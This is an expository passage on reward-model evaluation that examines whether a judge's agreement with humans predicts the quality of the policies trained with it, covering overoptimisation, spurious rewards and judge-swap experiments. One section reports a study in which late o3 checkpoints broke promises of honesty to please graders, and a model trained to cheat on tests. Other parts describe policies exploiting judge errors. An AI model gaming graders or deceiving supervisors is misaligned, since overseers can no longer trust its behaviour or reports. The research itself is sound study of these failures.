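A small calculation shows how this can happen in training. Suppose that the quality of an answer is

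quality = 0.5 × judge score − 2 × invented references.

Among answers with the same number of invented references, an extra point from the judge goes with half a point more quality. Among answers with the same score, each invented reference goes with two points less. Training raises the average score by 2 and the average number of invented references by 1. The change in quality is then

0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = −1.

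The proportion of this effect that the score explains is 1 − (−2)/(−1) = −1, one of the impossible-looking values from earlier.

An agreement test before training would probably miss the problem, because a flaw that is rare in the starting policy's answers hardly affects measured agreement. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an invented reference, the judge adds two points for it, and scores have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.98.

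VanderWeele, in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), traces the paradox to three possible sources. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate; something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome; or the treatment may improve the surrogate in different people from those who benefit when it improves. For a judge's score, three conditions are together enough to rule the paradox out:

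1. At any given score, the trained policy's answers are on average at least as good as the starting policy's: E[Y | S = s, Z = 1] ≥ E[Y | S = s, Z = 0].
2. Among the starting policy's answers, a higher score never goes with lower average quality.
3. Training does not reduce the share of answers above any score: P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s.

The proof first moves the starting policy's answers up the scale until their scores match the trained policy's distribution. The second and third conditions ensure that this cannot lower average quality. The proof then replaces these answers with the trained policy's answers at the same scores, which cannot lower average quality under the first condition.

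Training with a judge usually meets the third condition because training raises the score, and a developer can confirm this without human labels. The second condition is plausible over the range of scores in the agreement test, but a trained policy often gets scores that the starting policy almost never got, and there is little evidence about quality at those scores. The first condition fails in the example above, where the trained policy's answers are two points worse at every score, and it will fail whenever training leads the policy to answers that the judge overrates. Checking the first two conditions requires human ratings of answers from both policies. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that, unlike those in earlier work, are testable because they involve only observed data. Testing them still requires observing the true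 endpoint, at least in an earlier experiment.

Best-of-n is a special case in which the first condition and Prentice's capture criterion both hold exactly, because it picks an answer purely by its score. For a given prompt, a chosen answer that scores 9 is no different from any other answer scoring 9 that the policy might have written. Best-of-n can still make answers worse if the highest scores go to answers that exploit the judge's errors.

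### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised policies against each small model, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the scores from both the small model and the gold judge.

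They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the judge's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

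With the round numbers α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula that Gao and colleagues used, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 22,000 answers per prompt, the gain falls to 1.20, although the small model's score is still rising. A developer who compared these two points would see the surrogate paradox. But even the overoptimised policy is better than the starting policy, so whether there is a paradox depends on which policies are compared.

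The study also contains some early evidence on agreement as a surrogate. Larger reward models, and those trained on more labels, gave higher peaks. Reward models with the same error on held-out pairs seemed about equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, though Gao and colleagues called the evidence for this weak. This gives some support to choosing judges by agreement, but the candidates were more alike than judges in practical use. They were all the same kind of model and learned from the same gold judge, which also scored the finished policies.

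Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall and shown that the decline can be reduced. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models cautiously, for instance by using the lowest of their scores, largely removed the decline under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that such combinations reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. The point at which the decline begins depends on the judge, the algorithm and the precautions, so a curve fitted to one judge does not show where the decline will begin with another.

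### Why one experiment is not enough

Passing every test within one experiment would not show that a surrogate predicts results across experiments. Schultzberg proves that neither kind of validity implies the other, using a simple construction for each direction.

In the first case, mentioned earlier, a higher surrogate value helps in half the trials and harms in the other half. The numbers below are for four trials in which Prentice's criteria hold exactly.

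| Trial | Effect on surrogate | Change in outcome per point of surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A one-point gain on the surrogate accompanied a benefit in one trial and a harm in another. The same was true of a two-point gain, so even the size of the gain does not help predict the outcome.

In the second construction, a treatment raises both the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, δ, but random variation in the two is unrelated:

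S = δZ + noise, Y = δZ + other noise.

Within each trial, the surrogate has no correlation with the outcome among patients on the same treatment, and adjusting for it does not reduce the treatment effect, so the proportion explained is zero. Yet across trials with different values of δ, the treatment's effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome.

Agreement could be a surrogate of this second kind. It cannot distinguish between answers within a policy's output, but judges with higher agreement might still reliably train better policies. Its inability to pass a single-experiment test is therefore not evidence against it. Relating changes in agreement to changes in outcome requires only one value of each per judge swap, so one agreement score per judge is enough.

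One swap is not enough. Suppose judge A agrees with people five points more often than judge B, and the policy trained with A wins by three points. The higher agreement may be the reason, or A may spread its scores more usefully, or the training run may have been lucky. As Schultzberg points out, a single past comparison cannot separate a stable relationship from the peculiarities of that case. The alternative is to use a series of comparisons, as Freedman and colleagues noted in 1992, citing an analysis that correlated tumour response with survival over a series of breast cancer trials. For judges, this means a series of swaps. If agreement had no bearing on the outcome, the judge with higher agreement would still produce the better policy in all of five independent swaps about 3 per cent of the time, and in all of four about 6 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent level, even evidence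 about the direction of the relationship therefore takes at least five swaps.

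## Why judges with equal agreement train different models

A judge's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, while a policy learns from the judge's scores on answers the policy itself writes. Under one convenient assumption about the judge's errors, higher accuracy still always produces a better policy. When the assumption fails, two judges with the same accuracy can train very different policies.

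### When accuracy predicts the outcome

Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers and the judge's scores for them are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other is an elliptical cloud. If ρ is the correlation between them, the judge's accuracy on random pairs of answers is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

An accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to ρ = 0.71. The gain in quality from best-of-n, measured in standard deviations, is

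gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution).

The expected maximum is 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.83 for 256. A judge with 75 per cent accuracy therefore improves the answers by 1.25 standard deviations under best-of-16 and by 2.00 under best-of-256. With 80 per cent accuracy, the gains are 1.43 and 2.29. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty follows the same pattern, because the best policy at a given KL divergence gains ρ√(2 × KL). With either method, the more accurate judge produces the larger gain at any given level of optimisation.

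*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this assumption in which the judge's score is the true quality plus independent normal noise, and calculates numerically how much of a rise in the score is real. The real fraction is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true quality, so at 75 per cent accuracy half of the rise is real.

They then compared this prediction with best-of-n results for reward models they had trained on partly corrupted labels. For some pairs of judge and gold judge, the results were far from the predicted curve. Quality hardly dropped with one gold judge, however large they made n, but dropped noticeably for nearly every judge with another, although the accuracies were similar. Independent noise can't produce such a drop, so these judges must have been making a more damaging kind of error.

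### A rare error that selection finds

Suppose the judge with 75 per cent accuracy is altered only so that it gives top marks to every answer of one bad kind. These answers are two standard deviations below average and make up 1 per cent of all answers. About 2 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one of them, and the altered judge gets nearly all of those pairs wrong. If the original judge got three quarters of them right, accuracy falls by 1.5 points, and it could not fall by more than about two.

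Best-of-n picks a bad answer whenever the n draws include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15 per cent for 16 draws and 92 per cent for 256. The table also includes a third judge that loses the same 1.5 points of accuracy through ordinary noise.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Gain, best-of-16 | Gain, best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0 | +1.25 | +2.00 |
| Slightly noisier | 73.5 | +1.19 | +1.90 |
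| Overrates 1% of answers | 73.5 | +0.77 | −1.69 |

The noisier judge is nearly as useful as the original. The judge that overrates bad answers is somewhat worse under best-of-16, and under best-of-256 it is much worse than picking an answer at random. Accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of 2.7 points, which is too wide to distinguish the three judges. Someone who read the 20 or so affected pairs would probably spot the overrating within minutes.

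Making the error rarer only increases the number of draws needed before a bad pick becomes likely. If the judge overrates a share ε of the answers, about 3/ε draws make a bad pick 95 per cent likely. Fluri and colleagues make the general point in a 2024 paper subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret", where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Wen, Lou and colleagues note that theoretical work of this kind assumes access to the true reward function, which nobody has for human preferences. The results are useful as warnings, but a developer can't use them to calculate the regret of a real policy.

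### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to stop a policy from exploiting the judge's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this can work depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but the policy can still find them.

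If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and giving answers no better than before. Such a policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time but occasionally writes something that the judge greatly overrates. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that writes an answer scoring over 1,000 once in a thousand times raises its average score by more than a point. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.013, less than a hundredth of the figure for best-of-16. With normally distributed errors, the same gain requires a larger KL divergence as the scores get more extreme, so the KL penalty does discourage this strategy.

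Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings scored too highly by the larger model. Using the best string in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

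Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why policies overoptimise against reward models like these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation happens because the independence assumption fails. It does fail for the judge that overrates 1 per cent of answers, whose errors are large exactly where quality is low. That judge could cause harm even if it scored answers from 1 to 10, a scale on which heavy tails are impossible.

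A judge's errors can cause problems even when they don't favour bad answers. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that is right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But the very highest scores all go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise, so as selection gets stricter, the gain in quality levels off at one standard deviation.

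### Judges that barely separate a policy's answers

A judge can rank every pair correctly and still be poor at training a policy. Suppose a judge gives almost every competent essay about a 9 and every incoherent one about a 2, with tiny differences in the right order within each group. Its scores can train a weak policy that writes both kinds of essay. A stronger policy that writes only competent essays gets nearly the same reward for all of them, so it has little to learn from.

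Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores across answers that the policy itself writes to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller thus multiplies this minimum time by ten. They also prove two consequences, for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for each possible answer:

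- A perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate judge gives some good answer a much higher score than everything else.
- For two different starting policies, the better of two judges can be different, even if the policies are equally good at the start.

If the only problem with a judge's scores is that they fall in a narrow range, the developer can rescale them, as GRPO does for each prompt unless the scores are tied. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their judges on a common scale before comparing them. The remaining difference was that some judges spread out their scores for the policy's own answers, while others used most of their range for other answers.

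In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several judges and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge. They trained five of the judges on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold judge's scores without changing its rankings. The table shows four of these judges and the gold judge.

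| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold judge | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |
| Compressed gold judge | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed gold judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did. During the first couple of passes through the data, a less accurate judge even improved the policy more than the gold judge did, although the gold judge also scored the result. After one pass, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of judges,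 and Razin and colleagues point out that the compressed gold judge, which is artificial, contributes to the negative correlation with accuracy.

Noise can also make a judge's scores vary widely, so high variance does not make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the gold judge's scores did not rise by as much. The best judge depended on the starting policy, as the theory predicts.

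Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. When Razin and colleagues trained for long enough with an inaccurate judge, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Learning speed doesn't matter for best-of-n, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice there. Two equally accurate judges may therefore work equally well for best-of-n but produce very different models in a short training run.

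### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy weights every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how different errors affect a policy during training and finds that some are harmless and a few speed up learning.

| Error | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful | The policy learns to write it |
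| A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually harmless | Training still makes it less likely |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless for a while | It has little influence on the updates |
| A mediocre answer that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be helpful | The policy moves on to better answers |

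Helpful errors are the surprising entry. In the simplest version of the theory, training strengthens an answer at a rate equal to its current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Common answers therefore have a large head start. In one of their simulations the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose that the policy writes the best answer 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 20 per cent. Its average score is −0.62, so the rates are

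best answer: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016

mediocre answer: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284.

The mediocre answer grows about 18 times as fast and soon becomes the most common. The average score is then close to 0.8, the best answer is rarer than before, and its advantage over the average has shrunk to 0.2, so progress nearly stops. A judge that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this, because only the best answer would be above average. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

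The entry on rare answers is compatible with the example in which overrating 1 per cent of answers ruins best-of-256, because 1 per cent isn't rare by the standard of the theorem behind that entry. The theorem covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be, with the limit shrinking exponentially. A training step with 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, a typical size in research, would include about 20 of the overrated answers, all with top marks, so the policy would easily find them.

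The theory covers a simple kind of policy, one prompt at a time, and exact updates rather than updates estimated from samples. To test whether it helps in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used ArmoRM as the gold judge. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the models' improvement slightly better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write the answers didn't consistently help.

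A second experiment tested the risk of getting stuck. Qwen3-1.7B had to write answers that met two formatting requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward worked.

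Many human graders would also give half marks to a half-correct answer. A judge that copies them will agree with them more closely than an all-or-nothing judge does, but will sometimes train a worse policy. A judge also gets full credit for accuracy when it approves answers that are right for the wrong reasons, even though rewarding those answers can reinforce faulty reasoning, as Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Is Not Enough*.

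### Gains that owe nothing to the judge

A policy sometimes improves even though the judge's verdicts contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO under several reward rules. The model started at 49.4 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
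| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Coin-toss verdicts, which are unrelated to the truth, produced nearly three quarters of the gain from perfect verdicts. In a judge-swap experiment with this model and benchmark, the gains from a useless judge and a perfect one would differ by only about eight points. All realistic judges would fall within that range, so agreement would seem to matter much less than it does elsewhere. Coin-toss verdicts and wrong labels usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

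Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to write its reasoning as Python code, which it can't run. The model was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did this and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. Every spurious reward made the tendency more common, raising it from 65 per cent of answers to about 90 or more. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so with a cap of 20 per cent, a choice with a probability of 0.50 can gain 0.10 in one step, while one at 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

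Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 test. They gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, its figure was zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability.

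*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with an analysis of the model's internal layers. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this account. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of the Qwen model's tokens (the word fragments it writes), and that switching it off often improved the results. Random rewards also helped other models, including a Llama model already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, which rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps before its training became unstable. They conclude that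 random rewards help only strong models, and that memorised tests are not the cause.

Their case against clipping is good, but their alternative is less convincing. By their own account, the models behind that Llama model had also seen MATH-500. In their mathematical model, random rewards destroy, on average, all the signal that correct verdicts would give, however strong the policy is. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. For a judge-swap experiment, the cause matters less than the size of the effect, which a developer can measure by including a judge that decides by coin toss. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls.

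### Policies that learn to please the grader

A policy can earn high rewards by doing what its developers want or by working out what the judge will reward. Both strategies produce the same answers when the judge is right, so even a perfectly accurate judge rewards them equally. They lead to different behavior when the judge makes a mistake or when nobody is grading.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the strategies apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that graders reward a certain behaviour and that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks. If each copy does what it was taught graders reward, the model is *reward-seeking*. The documents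 describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them.

The documents had to state a conflicting preference for someone else. In early trials they described only one party's preference. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. With conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please, on a set of short Python tasks.

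Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward finishing the task (%) | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward honesty (%) |
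|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. On 14 coding evaluations that tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at learning from documents.

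The evidence has weaknesses. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the models didn't always recall what the documents had taught them. In the promise task, both sets of documents made the early version *more* honest than it was without any documents, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate. But the late gap of 78 points, from about 300 runs in each condition, is far too large to be due to chance.

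The judge's mistakes seem to make reward-seeking worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's side by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training against a judge that can be cheated may therefore teach a policy to look for what graders want in general, as well as the particular cheat. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training policies on judges of different accuracy and measuring reward-seeking in each. The o3 versions all came from a single run, so they show that the tendency can grow during training but not how much of it depends on the choice of judge.

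## Experiments that swap reward models

Judges that agree equally well with humans can train different policies, but theory does not establish how often this happens. Several research groups have run experiments that swap reward models to find out.

This line of work began with three studies from 2024. Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by corrupting the training labels. Frick and colleagues took nine existing reward models and had people vote on the policies trained with them. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Later, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested many more reward models, and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) measured agreement with individual users' preferences.

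Each reward model counts as one trial in the correlations below. Pearson's r compares the figures themselves, and Spearman's ρ compares ranks.

| Study | Reward models | Accuracy measured on | Starting policy and method | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct, best-of-1,280 | Gold judge's score | ρ = 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct, PPO | Gold judge's score | ρ = 0.61 |
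| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Human votes | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO | Blind human votes | r = 0.77 |
| Chen and colleagues | Saved versions of 3 | Answers to factual questions | T5, PPO | Other reward models' scores | Not reported |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | RewardBench 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | r = 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | RewardBench 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, PPO | Nine benchmarks | r = 0.72 |
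| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Personalized RewardBench | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, best-of-16 | A language model's ratings | ρ = 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Personalized RewardBench | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, PPO | A language model's ratings | ρ = 0.37 |

Malik and colleagues published their PPO results without a correlation. Their scores give a correlation of 0.72, which is quite misleading for reasons explained below.

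### Reward models that differ only in label noise

Wen and colleagues collected 112,400 preference pairs and trained ten reward models on them, flipping a different share of the labels for each to vary the models' quality in a controlled way. Each reward model then served as the gold judge, with the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 combinations. These combinations are far from independent because they all come from the same ten reward models.

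The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a candidate achieved:

(quality with the candidate − starting quality) / (quality with the gold judge − starting quality).

The gold judge measures quality in all three places. A value of 1 means optimising against the candidate worked as well as optimising against the gold judge, and a negative value means the policy got worse.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. By the standard that Prasad and colleagues applied to cancer surrogates, the first correlation is medium and the second is low. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

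These figures probably overstate how well accuracy works as a surrogate. Flipped labels add random mistakes to every kind of answer, which is close to the independent noise under which accuracy works best. The candidates also shared a base model and most of their training data with the gold judge. Wen and colleagues also used best-of-n to test reward models that differed in other ways. In one experiment, they varied the size of the underlying model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In another, they varied the amount of training data, and the correlation was much lower, possibly because the reward models had such similar accuracy.

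They expected accuracy to work better under best-of-n, because it only picks among answers the starting policy might write anyway, while PPO can train the policy to write answers that were unlikely at the start. A KL penalty should therefore help by keeping the PPO policy closer to the starting policy. In a follow-up with the same reward models, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a moderate one and 0.63 with a larger one. But the main experiment also had no penalty, and its correlation was 0.61, so a good part of the apparent benefit could be noise.

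### The strongest evidence for accuracy

The experiment by Frick and colleagues is the best argument for choosing judges by agreement, because people rather than a gold judge supplied both the labels and the final verdict. The team used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine reward models scored all the answers, and the top-scoring one became the better answer in a training pair. The worse answer came from a randomly chosen rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. DPO then trained one policy per reward model.

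The policies were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users of the website compare two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their votes gave each policy an Arena score, with a margin of error of about ±10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
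| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

The two most accurate reward models produced the two best policies. Frick and colleagues compared many possible predictors of policy quality, including how well a reward model ranks whole models and how well it identifies correct answers to test questions. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Using the overall accuracies in the table gives a slightly lower correlation of 0.71.

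Differences between the policies were modest. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy, which on the usual Elo scale means that people prefer it about 55 per cent of the time. Four of the nine policies scored below the starting policy, although by less than the margin of error, so a developer who picked one of those four reward models would have seen no measurable improvement from training.

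A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole language models barely predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the human ranking of 20 language models, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it was the least accurate on single pairs of answers, and the policy trained with it ended up worse than the starting policy. This fits with how DPO works, since DPO learns from single pairs of answers by one model.

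The accuracies are surprisingly low. A baseline that prefers longer answers agreed with 59.8 per cent of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models achieved. Even so, the policy trained with OffsetBias, one of those three, was the fourth best. ArmoRM, which was the gold judge in the experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, beat the length baseline by less than a percentage point.

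The experiment also favoured accuracy because Chatbot Arena users cast both the votes that measured accuracy and the votes that compared the policies. A reward model that shared those users' taste in style would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the measures based on correct answers predicted them as well as before.

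Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the remaining differences in score were small and may have had little to do with quality. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the test. Malik and colleagues suspect something like this, because scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for the team's own.

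### Accurate reward models that trained worse policies

Chen and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that high accuracy can itself be a disadvantage. They saved separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness at many points during training. They then used these to train T5 language models with PPO to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, and plotted the results against the reward models' accuracy. In all three tasks, the best language model was trained with a moderately accurate reward model. They conclude that very accurate reward models cause overfitting.

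The evidence is weak. The T5 models are small and old, and the largest has fewer than a billion parameters. The reward models' accuracy on the relevance task ranged from 49 to 69 per cent, so the "highly accurate" one was wrong in nearly a third of cases. The reward models that scored the finished policies were hardly better, with accuracies of 70, 78 and 71 per cent on the three tasks.

A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues looked for the single best policy and did not report a correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality. If they had compared 20 versions of a reward model and accuracy made no difference, a version other than the most accurate one would train the best policy 95 per cent of the time. This would often happen even if accuracy helped on average, because training results are noisy.

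The versions also differed in the size and spread of their scores, which can grow as a reward model trains and which affect how fast a policy learns. On relevance, the winning reward model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but on factuality its rewards were higher and less variable. The study is a reasonable warning against assuming that the final gains in accuracy are always worthwhile, but it does not establish that a developer should prefer a mediocre judge.

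Malik and colleagues found more convincing cases of accurate reward models that trained worse policies. Their RewardBench 2 test has 1,865 prompts, mostly unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

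| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score, best-of-16 | Policy's score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with prompts unlike those in PPO | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

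(The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest accuracy and gave the best results under best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. The most accurate of all 17 reward models raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model with a score of 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap.

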